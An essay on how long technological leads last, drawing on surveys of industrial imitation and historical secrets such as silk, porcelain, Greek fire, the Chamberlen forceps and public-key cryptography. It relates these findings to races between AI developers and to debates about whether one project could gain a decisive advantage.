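# How Long Technological Leads Last: Copying, Secrecy and First Movers, from Silk to AI

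## What a technological lead is and why its duration matters for AI

A technological lead is the advantage that an inventor, a firm or a country has while nobody else can do the same thing. Leads vary widely in length. In 1945 the Chicago businessman Milton Reynolds came across a ballpoint pen in Buenos Aires, and before the end of October he was selling his own version in a New York department store. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, had forceps for difficult births and kept the design secret for more than a century. The forceps were probably easier to make than the pen, since they are little more than a pair of curved metal blades with a joint. The Chamberlens kept their lead by making sure that no rival saw the forceps, because seeing them would have been enough to copy them.

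People worry about both short and long leads in artificial intelligence. A developer with a short lead may feel unable to stop and check its work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), warned that a tight race makes it more likely that a developer can win only by skipping every safety method that takes time or reduces performance. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* similarly argues that spying tends to shorten the leader's lead and sour relations between competitors, which raises the risk of accidents. But a long lead gives one developer a great deal of power, and nothing guarantees that the developer will use the extra time for safety.

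### Two ways to measure a lead

Suppose a single number could describe how far a developer has got. Write L(t) for the leader's level at date t and F(t) for the follower's. The lead in time at date t is the smallest T for which

F(t + T) = L(t).

The lead, T, is how long the follower will need to get to where the leader is now. If the follower never gets there, no such T exists and the lead is permanent.

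Under this definition, T depends on when the follower will match the leader's current capability, so nobody can measure today's lead yet. Observers can measure how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has today. If a follower has just matched what the leader could do nine months ago, then the lead nine months ago was nine months. The lead may be longer or shorter now.

The lead in ideas is the number of useful discoveries that the leader has and the follower lacks. If the leader has 100 discoveries, and the follower has 80 of them and adds ten a year, the lead is 20 ideas, or two years. If the whole field then speeds up, the leader might some years later have 1,000 discoveries and the follower 950, with the follower adding 100 a year. The lead in ideas would have grown to 50, but the lead in time would have dropped to six months. The reverse can happen in a field where discoveries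 are becoming rarer. A gap of only ten ideas lasts five years if the follower finds two a year.

A lead in ideas is easily confused with a lead in years. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project might dominate the world even if AI progressed without sudden jumps. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he guessed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough, but he withdrew a key step of the argument, that the front-runner would probably keep such a lead. He had treated a growing hoard of ideas as if it were a lead in years, but a lead in years shrinks when everybody speeds up.

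### How rivals catch up

Replication means a rival's achieving the same capability, by whatever route. There are five main ones.

1. The rival reads what the leader has published, such as papers, patents or computer code. In 2017, according to Bostrom, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Employers had a selfish reason to allow this, because talented young researchers want to show other people what they can do. The leading AI developers have since become a good deal more guarded.
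2. The rival buys or borrows the thing itself and works out how it functions or how somebody made it. This is reverse engineering. Anything on sale is open to it, though a manufacturing step that leaves no trace in the product is fairly safe.
3. The rival hires people who have done the work. They bring tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but cannot fully write down.
4. The rival spies, and steals documents, samples or computer files.
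5. The rival gets there alone. Strictly, independent rediscovery requires that no information passes from the first inventor to the second, and real cases are often murkier, because merely hearing that something works is a strong hint about where to look.

Secrecy can hinder the first four routes but does very little about the fifth. Legal protection is less consistent. A patent stops others from using an invention even if they rediscover it independently, but the inventor has to publish the design to get one, and it eventually expires. Trade-secret law punishes theft but mostly allows rediscovery and reverse engineering.

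Lack of skill can hold a rival back even when the leader hides nothing. Copying an idea takes time and effort, so, as Bostrom points out, the originator may be the only one using it for a while, even without legal protection. He also notes that firms do original research partly to build what economists call absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use other people's research. A firm that has let its own research lapse may be unable to use even a freely available paper.

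A rival that knows how to build a technology may still lack the capital or scarce materials to do it. A government could have complete drawings of an atomic bomb and still have no enriched uranium. Better information doesn't remove that shortage, although it may save the rival from spending money on approaches that fail.

### What there is to copy in AI

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training, an automatic process that runs the model on vast numbers of examples or tasks and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the results. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file, the program and suitable computers can use the model's abilities.

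Computing power, or "compute", is the amount of calculation that a developer's chips can perform. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, uses large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months. Answering one question with the finished model takes a tiny fraction of that compute. Rivals who want to repeat the training therefore face the obstacles of capital and scarce materials in full, but they can avoid the largest part of the cost by obtaining the finished model's file instead.

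Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* lists start-ups, researchers and smaller governments among those who save on computing costs as a result. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the lag of open-weight models behind the leading closed models at less than a year.

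Other developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access, so customers see only the model's outputs. A competitor can still train a second model on those outputs, a method called distillation. As in reverse engineering, the competitor needs only the product, but distillation can reproduce a good part of the first model's behaviour without revealing how its developer achieved it.

None of these shortcuts gives a rival everything the leader has. A copy of the weights file does not come with the training data, the record of failed experiments, or the engineers. A rival who copies the file matches the leader at one point in time but may then fall behind again, because building the next model takes know-how that the file does not supply.

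### Could one project run away with it?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take over the world. Katja Grace summarised the argument for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Whether that is enough depends on the takeoff, the climb from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. A one-year lead could be decisive if the climb takes weeks, but would hardly matter if it takes several decades. At speeds in between, a second project might begin its climb before the first had finished and still be far less capable when the first finished. Bostrom also thought the winner might be a small team that put the last pieces together, if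 most of the necessary insights were already public.

A few years earlier, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated the same question in a series of blog posts, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability". By fast he meant weeks or hours, though he added that his argument would still hold if the increase took two years. He expected it to be fast because an AI that improves the algorithms it thinks with becomes better at making the next improvement. He expected it to be local because AI systems of different designs could not easily use what the others had learned. Two of them might see the same apple, he wrote, but think about it in what were in effect different languages. Each system's gains would then compound without helping the others much.

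Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would matter enormously but rejected the idea that one project would pull far ahead of the rest. His favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse and a working hypertext system in 1968. The team was as well placed as any to keep improving its own tools until it left everyone behind, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought it never pulled ahead because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also expected AI designs to converge on shared standards, as other technologies have, which would make a competitor's improvements easier to understand and copy. Yudkowsky thought the feedback from Engelbart's tools was too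 weak, because better software didn't improve the brains of the people using it.

Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded system would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He believed Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

Hanson and Yudkowsky touched on secrecy only briefly. Hanson remarked that if the process took two years and outsiders could see it after one, the world might have a year to destroy the machine. Yudkowsky answered that keeping security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". Hanson returned to the point in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage reproduced in Luke Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016). He wrote that the runaway scenario depends on a very powerful set of design innovations that one team could find first and then keep secret for long enough. He doubted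 that any such set existed, arguing that in sixty years of AI research a system's overall design had made only a modest difference to its performance, and that most research progress did not come from a few geniuses.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, quantified the doubt in a guest contribution to Grace's notes. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group does research more slowly than the rest of the world and earns more by selling its invention than by keeping it to itself. By his estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One reader objected that a project need not outproduce the whole world if it can overpower a crucial part of it, such as the armed forces. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. His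 figures assume that the team starts small, and the barrier looks lower for a developer that already spends many billions.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the only attempt so far to assess the debate's side predictions, concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. Readers disputed several of its judgments, and two of them favored Yudkowsky where the post had favored Hanson, on whether AI systems can share what they have learned. A narrow result on side issues is weak evidence about the main issue, which is how much of a leader's progress its rivals can obtain, and how soon.

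### The trouble with famous cases

History offers some evidence, since people have long hidden and stolen inventions, but the record is biased because a secret that nobody ever found out leaves no trace. Historians know about the Chamberlens' forceps only because the design eventually emerged. The best-kept secrets are missing from any collection of cases, which makes secrecy look weaker than it was. When Grace suggested a study of how well secrecy works for large projects, her list of cases included the Manhattan Project, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park and the Stuxnet computer worm, all of which eventually became public.

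Inventions that nobody wanted to copy cause a different error. Most are missing from the history books, and those that remain can look like long leads, even though the owner had no competitors and a determined one might have caught up in six months. Famous races probably make copying look faster than it is for ordinary inventions, because they became famous when at least two sides badly wanted the same thing and were willing to pay for it. But they may be the better comparison for frontier AI, since many companies and governments want it.

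People could disagree about what even a perfect sample means. Hanson held that ideas about the distant future should first work on familiar cases. Yudkowsky replied that familiar cases usually fit more than one explanation. For example, the steady growth in the power of computer chips could depend on time alone, on rising investment, or on how fast human engineers think. All three explanations fit the past about equally well, and their predictions differ only when something other than a human engineer does the work. A record of how long human rivals took to copy human inventors has the same weakness.

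The sampling problem, at least, can be partly solved by starting from a list compiled without knowing how each case would end. The list could include every new product in an industry over twenty years, or hundreds of firms that answered the same survey questions about copying.

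## How quickly rivals have copied industrial inventions

For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 100 American firms in the early 1980s on how soon competitors learned what they were doing. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year of its development.

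If a project took three years, competitors would usually have heard of it before it was half finished. But even a competitor that understands a product still has to make its own version.

### From a leak to a working copy

In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield described a 1981 study he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner on how much that second step costs. The study covered 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They picked the firms more or less at random from the major ones in the northeastern United States, and the products in the same way from the firms' recent launches. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated what a copy would take.

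The economists defined imitation cost to include everything from applied research to building a plant and starting up production and marketing. They measured imitation time from the start of the imitator's research to the day its version went on sale. On average, a copy cost about 65% as much as the original and took about 70% as long.

So a copier saved only about a third. The saving was probably this small partly because copying was defined to include building a factory, and knowing that the product works doesn't make the factory cheaper. The products also varied very widely around the averages. For about half of them, copying took either less than 40% of the time the original had taken or longer than the original. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, even though the copies were no better than the originals. Often this was because the first firm had long experience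 with related products, which gave it know-how that its patents did not reveal and that outsiders could not easily get.

A much larger survey found similar results. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked research managers how long a firm would typically need to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. They received answers from 650 managers in 130 lines of business. The table shows the number of industries by their managers' median answer.

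| Innovation to be copied | A year or less | 1 to 3 years | More than 3 years | Not possible in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major product, patented | 8 | 64 | 48 | 9 |
| Major product, unpatented | 25 | 89 | 13 | 2 |
| Typical product, patented | 44 | 72 | 10 | 3 |
| Typical product, unpatented | 85 | 39 | 5 | 0 |
| Major process, patented | 4 | 72 | 46 | 7 |
| Major process, unpatented | 22 | 84 | 19 | 4 |
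| Typical process, patented | 40 | 73 | 13 | 3 |
| Typical process, unpatented | 74 | 47 | 7 | 1 |

Managers in most industries thought that rivals could match an ordinary unpatented product within a year but would need one to three years to match a major innovation. Levin and colleagues compared this with Mansfield's survey of leaks, in which the median firm in nine out of ten industries thought that rivals understood a new product after six to twelve months. Rivals therefore typically take months or years to go from understanding a major innovation to selling their own version.

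Only a few firms in an industry can usually copy a rival's innovation. When Levin and colleagues asked how many firms were capable of duplicating a major innovation, the usual answer was three to five. For a typical innovation, it was six to ten. Other firms may read about the innovation in trade journals but lack the laboratories, plant and experienced staff to copy it. Some products are hard to copy even without good legal protection. Managers in the guided-missile industry and in several kinds of industrial machinery rated patents as fairly useless but copying as very expensive, probably because these products are so complex that taking one apart reveals only some of what a manufacturer needs to know.

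### How long the first firm stays alone

None of these figures is the length of a lead by itself. A rival has to hear of the product, decide to compete, and then build its own version. Measure everything in months from the start of the first firm's project, and let

- D be the time the first firm needs to reach the market,
- h be the time until the rival hears enough to act,
- d be the time the rival takes to decide,
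- r be the rival's development time as a fraction of D.

The rival reaches the market at h + d + rD and the first firm at D, so the first firm is alone for

A = h + d + rD − D.

For a five-year project, D is 60 months. This example uses the average ratio of 0.7 for r and six months for d. The value of d is a guess, because none of the surveys measured how long rivals take to decide.

Suppose first that the rival notices nothing until the product is on sale, and then needs another year to learn how it works. Then h = 72 and A = 72 + 6 + 42 − 60 = 60 months, so the first firm has the market to itself for five years.

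Suppose that word of the project leaks after 15 months, the middle of Mansfield's range for development decisions. Then A = 15 + 6 + 42 − 60 = 3 months. This is probably too short, because after 15 months there is no finished product to study, so the rival must solve more of the problems itself. If hearing early saves the rival no work, then r = 1 and the formula reduces to A = h + d, or 21 months, however long the project takes.

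The same average firm might therefore have the market to itself for anywhere from a few months to five years, depending mostly on when the rival starts. This range fits the one direct check available: Mansfield reported that competitors had copied 60% of the successful patented products in the sample within four years of launch. The estimate is still rough, because it combines averages from different sets of firms and assumes that rivals finish one step before beginning the next, which they don't do in practice.

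The formula also suggests why a lead in frontier AI might be shorter than an industrial one. The leading developers are all already building their next models, so none has to hear of a rival's project and then decide to enter. That removes much of h and d, and leaves the difference in how fast each developer can build.

### Products, processes and what protects them

A firm has to show people the product it sells, but it can keep a better way of making that product secret. Levin and colleagues asked managers to rate, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), different ways of protecting an innovation. As one would expect, the managers rated secrecy as more effective for processes than for products.

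| Means of protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 4.33 | 3.52 |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 |
| Lead time (being first) | 5.41 | 5.11 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.09 | 5.02 |
| Sales or service efforts | 5.59 | 4.55 |

Managers rated secrecy below patents for protecting products, but well above patents for protecting processes. They also rated reverse engineering as a better way to learn about a rival's products (4.83) than about its processes (4.07).

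Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reported how major American chemical firms expected to exploit their research abroad in the first five years. For entirely new products, they expected to rely mainly on exports in only 4% of projects, and otherwise planned to make the product in a foreign subsidiary or license it. For entirely new processes, they expected to rely mainly on exports in 83% of projects. They preferred to keep the process at home and export the goods made with it, because they thought it was much harder to tell whether a foreign firm was illegally copying a process than a product. An AI developer that sells access to a model but keeps its training methods secret has made a similar choice.

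It is a little odd, then, that the estimated copying times for products and processes are almost the same. One possible explanation, which the survey can't confirm or rule out, is that the managers were estimating how long duplication takes once a competitor starts, while secrecy helps mostly by keeping competitors from starting. That would lengthen h in the formula above without changing r.

Lead time scored higher than patents and secrecy for both products and processes, which can sound circular, as if being ahead were a way of staying ahead. But the managers were rating how well a firm could profit from an innovation, and a firm can earn a good deal before the copies arrive. Indeed, Levin and colleagues found almost no correlation between how highly managers rated lead time and how long copying took in their industry. A high score for lead time is therefore poor evidence that leads were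 long. (Whether early sales and experience help a firm to lengthen its lead is a separate question, which comes up later.)

Managers thought the best way to learn about a rival's technology was to do research of their own. They rated it 5.00 for products and 4.76 for processes, ahead of licensing, reverse engineering, publications and hiring the rival's researchers. A firm may well aim such research at working out what a competitor has done, so it isn't quite independent rediscovery.

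#### Patents

Patents often did little to hold back rivals. The firms in the 1981 study estimated that a patent had raised the cost of copying by a median of 11%, or about 30% for prescription drugs and about 7% for electronics and machinery. They believed that patents had delayed the first competitor by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%. *Innovation Versus Imitation* (1991), a survey of Swiss firms, also found that patents tend to make copying slower and more expensive.

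Levin and colleagues thought that drugs and other chemicals were exceptional because a court can easily check whether two molecules are identical. It is much harder to show that components of two complicated machines do the same job in substantially the same way. Managers in most industries said that competitors could legally invent around a patent. A patent can even help copiers, because it publishes the design. Mansfield mentioned two unpatented products that rivals would have copied more cheaply and quickly if the inventor had patented them.

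#### The turn towards secrecy

Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, repeated much of the exercise in 1994, surveying 1,478 research laboratories belonging to American manufacturers. To improve on the vague seven-point scale, they asked each laboratory what share of its innovations each form of protection had been effective for. Secrecy and lead time were the most effective for products, each at just over half of innovations. Secrecy was clearly the most effective for processes, and patents were the least effective for both.

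Secrecy's high score for products was new. Cohen and colleagues compared the two surveys across 33 matching industries, using only the large firms in their own sample to make it more like the earlier one. Secrecy was among the top two protections for products in none of these industries in 1983, but in 24 of them in 1994. For processes, the number rose from 12 to 31. The comparison uses ranks instead of scores because the surveys asked different questions. A separate pilot survey of 236 firms in 1995 also put secrecy just behind lead time and well ahead of patents for products. Cohen and his co-authors said they did not know what had caused the change, but it shows that ordinary manufacturers had come to see secrecy as one of their best defenses well before the current race in AI.

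### Has copying become faster?

Over the twentieth century, competitors began to enter new markets much sooner. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long each of 46 major new products had been on sale before competitors began to enter the market. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products that appeared between 1967 and 1986.

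The time competitors took to enter a market fell from 33 years to 3.4, but they may have been able to copy the product sooner. A firm that could have copied a product in 1900 but saw no market for it counts as a slow entrant. Agarwal and Gort found that growing markets had helped shorten the interval, but they attributed most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which had reduced the first firm's cost advantage.

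The trend does not seem to have continued with the internet. The best recent evidence is *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021), which analyzed a 2014 survey that had put Mansfield's questions to firms in Flanders, Belgium. Of the 423 small and medium-sized firms in the sample, all of which did research, about 65% said that important decisions about their research had leaked to competitors. The average leak took 15 months, in the middle of the range that American firms had given three decades earlier. Some 46% said that somebody had copied their products or processes in the past ten years. The copy appeared 19 months after launch on average, and in less than 18 months in 57% of cases.

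These times are less reliable than the percentages. Only 82 firms estimated the time to the leak and 97 the time to the copy, and in trial interviews managers had found the question about speed difficult even when asked for a rough guess. The 19-month average also covers only firms that were copied. More than half of the firms reported no copying, and including them would make the typical lead longer, by an amount nobody can calculate from the survey. With those reservations, there is no sign here that industrial secrets leak faster than they used to.

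In the Flemish data, firms whose research decisions had leaked were about 17 percentage points more likely to report imitation, after allowing for size, industry, exports and patents. This is consistent with rivals using the early warning to start work sooner.

Researchers can use citations to measure how knowledge spreads without relying on managers' memories. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, looked at the time between a piece of work and the later work that cites it. Between firms, the most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Between universities, and between universities and firms, the lag for science was about three years. They suggested that scientists' habit of publishing quickly to claim priority spreads information faster than the patent system does, though they allowed for other explanations.

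The citation lag of three or four years is consistent with Mansfield's one year, because a citation appears only after somebody has learned of the work, done further research and published it. The lag was shorter in industries whose firms did more research, as one would expect if absorptive capacity matters.

### The spread of use is a different quantity

Studies of economic growth report some much longer lags, but these measure differences in how intensively countries use a technology, not leads in know-how. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) describes one such measure, the usage lag, which Diego Comin and co-authors had developed. A country's usage lag for a technology is the number of years since the United States last used it as little as that country does today. In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years.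 Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

Spaniards in 2002 could buy the same computers as everybody else, so Spain's 13-year lag in computer use does not mean its engineers needed another 13 years to work out how an American computer functioned. A usage lag depends on incomes, prices and existing equipment, and Comin and Mestieri reported that it closely tracks how far a country's income per person is behind that of the United States.

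Adoption is slow within one country too. Mansfield found that important new techniques in American coal mining, steel, railroads and brewing generally took more than ten years from their first commercial use to reach all the major firms. Some firms may have lacked the knowledge, but a firm whose old machines still work also has good reason to wait. Usage lags affect how soon a technology changes an economy, but they are a poor guide to how long a determined rival would need to match the leader.

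### Whom the surveys missed

Most of the detailed evidence on copying comes from established American manufacturers. Levin and colleagues left out firms without publicly traded shares, which excluded most small start-ups. Start-ups may copy faster than large competitors, or they may lack the factories to copy at all, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

The 1981 study also leaves out foreign competitors. Mansfield, in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, found that Japanese firms tended to develop new products and processes faster and more cheaply than American ones, but apparently only when they built on technology from outside the firm. A Japanese firm might therefore have copied an American product faster than the American rivals in the 1981 study did.

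That study also counted only legal imitation, so its cost and time ratios leave out theft. Managers can't report leaks they never noticed, which probably makes leaks look rarer than they were. A firm may notice a copied product in a shop, but a copied process is hidden inside the rival's factory.

The largest gap in this evidence concerns exceptional inventions. Most of these studies describe typical products, or ones that an industry's managers would call major, and a median can hide a lead that lasts for decades. The survey by Levin and colleagues hints at such cases. In nine of 129 industries, the median manager thought that competitors could not duplicate a major patented product in time to matter, and in two industries the median manager thought the same of an unpatented one.

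## Inventions that stayed secret for decades

Some older secrets lasted far longer than the leads in the industrial surveys, although their usual dates exaggerate how long. It is fairer to count from when a rival first wanted the invention. Chinese farmers had been making silk for more than two thousand years before anyone in Rome could buy it, but the Romans were not trying to copy it during that time because they had never seen any.

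### Silk

Chinese silk farmers raised a domesticated moth and fed its caterpillars on mulberry leaves. They killed the pupae before they could break out of their cocoons, then unwound each cocoon as one long thread. Buyers could learn almost none of this from the finished cloth. Rich Romans were already spending heavily on silk when Pliny the Elder described it as a down that the Chinese combed off tree leaves. In the second century, the Greek traveller Pausanias correctly reported that silk came from a small animal, but he thought the animal had eight legs and ate until it burst.

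There is little evidence that Chinese law punished silkworm smuggling with death, although popular histories often say it did. Silk farming spread first to Korea and Japan and later to Khotan, an oasis kingdom in what is now western China. According to legend, a princess carried silkworm eggs to Khotan in her headdress when she went to marry its king. The eggs reached the Byzantines around 552. The historian Procopius wrote that some monks who had lived in the east told the emperor Justinian how to make silk, then went back and brought him the eggs.

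The Mediterranean world bought silk for about six centuries before it began making its own, even though thousands of Chinese households knew the method throughout that time. Distance probably protected the secret better than any law, because hardly anyone who knew how to raise silkworms ever met a Roman. Even a perfect description of the method would not have been enough, because the silk moth is the product of long breeding and a newcomer needed live eggs to start. A small batch was sufficient, since the moths then multiplied.

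### Porcelain

Chinese potters were making true porcelain by the time of the Tang dynasty (618–907). They mixed kaolin, a white clay, with a crushed rock and fired the mixture at about 1,300°C until it turned hard, glassy and translucent. Portuguese ships began bringing porcelain to Europe in quantity in the sixteenth century. European potters could examine the imported pieces, but firing transforms the ingredients, and nobody yet knew enough chemistry to identify them from the finished product. For nearly two hundred years, European potters made only softer imitations.

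Augustus the Strong, the ruler of Saxony, ended China's lead over Europe in porcelain more or less by accident. He was holding a young alchemist, Johann Friedrich Böttger, in custody, hoping to get gold from him. Böttger joined the scientist Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, who had been melting minerals with large burning lenses, and by 1708 they had made porcelain. They had found their own recipe, which used alabaster in place of the rock in the Chinese one. Augustus opened a factory at Meissen in 1710. Two years later a French Jesuit in China, François Xavier d'Entrecolles, sent home a long letter describing the Chinese process. He had learned much of it from converts who worked in the trade, which suggests that the Chinese weren't guarding it very closely.

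Augustus the Strong, the ruler of Saxony, guarded the secret of making porcelain. He put his factory in a castle at Meissen, and its managers entrusted the recipes for the clay and the glaze to different men. But Claudius du Paquier, a court official in Vienna, wanted a factory too, and in 1717 he recruited a Meissen enameller, Christoph Conrad Hunger, who didn't know enough. In 1719 du Paquier recruited Samuel Stöltzel, who ran the Meissen kilns, and the Vienna factory was making porcelain the same year. Stöltzel went back to Meissen in 1720, but the Vienna factory kept going without him.

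People who had only finished bowls to study took two centuries to learn how to make porcelain, but a man who could hire staff who knew the secret obtained it after nine years.

### Greek fire

Byzantine sailors had a weapon that pumped burning liquid through a nozzle onto enemy ships. Kallinikos, a refugee from Syria, is traditionally credited with inventing it in about 672. It helped defeat two Arab attacks on Constantinople over the next fifty years. In the tenth century the emperor Constantine VII told his son to refuse any foreigner who asked for it, and to say that an angel had revealed it for Christians alone.

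Greek fire stayed secret even after an enemy captured the equipment. In 812 the Bulgarians took thirty-six of the nozzles and a stock of the liquid, but there is no record that they ever used them. The weapon probably needed a particular kind of petroleum, a way of heating and pumping it, and a crew who knew how to avoid burning their own ship. Arab forces had their own petroleum weapons, so rivals may have matched part of the effect in another way.

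The owner of a secret can lose it without anyone else learning it. Nobody else worked out how the Byzantines made Greek fire, and the exact recipe is still unknown. The Byzantines themselves seem to have stopped using it by the time crusaders took Constantinople in 1204. Perhaps too few people knew the recipe for it to be passed on reliably, or perhaps the empire lost its supply of oil.

### The Chamberlens' forceps

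Unlike the silk farmers, the Chamberlen family had to hide the instrument itself, the obstetrical forceps. According to later stories, they carried it to the bedside in a huge locked box and blindfolded the mother. *Some Observations on the Use of Obstetrical Forceps* (Donaldson, 1912) credits the invention to Peter Chamberlen, who lived in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, and reports that the family used it for three or four generations.

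The Chamberlen family kept the design of their obstetric forceps secret but openly claimed to have a better method of delivery. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen offered to sell the method to François Mauriceau, a leading French obstetrician, who tested him on a hopeless case. The mother died and there was no sale. Chamberlen then translated Mauriceau's textbook into English and advertised his family's method in the preface. In the 1810s the occupants of an Essex house that the family had owned until about 1715 (*Book Reviews*, 1819) found several versions of the instrument beneath a trapdoor in a closet. According to the physician Robert Gooch's lectures, in *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, the hoard also included a petition to the House of Commons hinting that the family would disclose the secret for money.

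By then the monopoly was nearly over. Phillips, in *Men-Midwives of the past*, traced the first published description of the forceps to Edmund Chapman in 1733, with a drawing two years later, and the earliest recorded use on a patient to William Giffard in April 1726. It isn't clear whether these men had reinvented the forceps or somebody had shown them a pair. White, in *The Obstetrical Forceps*, an 1878 lecture, credited both men with bringing the instrument into general use.

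Therefore, for about sixty years after Hugh Chamberlen's boast, other practitioners knew that something worked but did not publish what it was. One reason such a simple tool stayed unpublished for so long may be that midwives delivered most babies without instruments and called a surgeon mainly when the child was already dead.

### Public-key cryptography

Dates are much firmer for two modern secrets in cryptography, because both the secret discoverers and the public ones wrote dated papers.

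Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and distributing those keys was difficult for the armed forces. James Ellis worked on the problem at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. He recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, himself included, thought secure communication without a shared secret was obviously impossible, so nobody had a reason to look for it. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it. Only the receiver could subtract the noise. The scheme was impractical, but it needed no shared key because the recipient took part in the scrambling.

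Ellis proved in January 1970 that written messages could work the same way. His proof used three enormous public tables. The recipient picks a secret number k, looks it up in the first table and openly sends the result, x. The sender looks up x and the message p in the second table and sends back the result, z. The recipient then looks up z and k in the third table and finds p. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper who has the tables, x and z cannot work out the message.

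Nobody could build such tables, and Ellis's number theory was weak. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a workable version in November 1973. The recipient chooses two prime numbers, P and Q, and sends only their product N. The sender turns the message M into

C = M^N mod N,

which means the remainder after dividing M^N by N. To undo this, the recipient finds a number P′ for which PP′ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by Q − 1, and a number Q′ for which QQ′ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by P − 1. Raising C to the power P′ and dividing by Q then gives the remainder of M on division by Q. The same step with Q′ and P gives the other remainder, and the two together determine M.

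For example, let P = 3 and Q = 11, so that N = 33, and let the message be 2. The sender computes 2^33 mod 33, which is 8. The recipient uses P′ = 7 and Q′ = 1. Dividing 8^7 by 11 leaves a remainder of 2, and so does dividing 8 by 3. The only number below 33 with both remainders is 2, so that is the message. An eavesdropper who sees 33 and 8 would have to split 33 into its primes to do the same. That is easy for 33 but extremely hard for a product of two very large primes.

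Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a public channel. Starting from a public number x, one sends x^a and the other sends x^b, keeping a and b secret. Each raises the number they receive to their own secret power, so both get x^(ab). At each step they keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed public number, which makes it very hard to recover a or b.

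Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT, made the same discoveries without knowing of the British work.

| Idea | Secret paper | Open publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | About 6½ years |
| A working method using two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 3½ years |
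| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | About 3 months |

The last gap is misleadingly short, because Williamson had the idea well before he wrote it up. Even so, none of the three leads reached seven years. GCHQ did keep secret for decades that it had been first, admitting it only in December 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

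GCHQ also misjudged how close its rivals were. Ellis judged in a classified paper of July 1976 that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their proposal work, according to *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history published by the American National Security Agency (NSA). A month later, the pair had made it work. In October an NSA official wrote a memo titled "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret".

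The outsiders soon went further. Ellis acknowledged that nobody in the closed community had anticipated the next family of schemes, which Ralph Merkle and Hellman based on a different mathematical problem, though these proved weak. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier (1998) wrote that the British had not thought of digital signatures either, because armies don't have the same problems as businesses. He also wrote that they had not seen their discovery as a solution to key management, which is hard to reconcile with Ellis's account, because Ellis begins with the difficulty of managing keys.

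### Differential cryptanalysis

The second mathematical secret, a way of attacking ciphers called differential cryptanalysis, lasted longer. A team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard around 1974, and the American government adopted it in 1977. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) revealed that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed the cipher to resist it.

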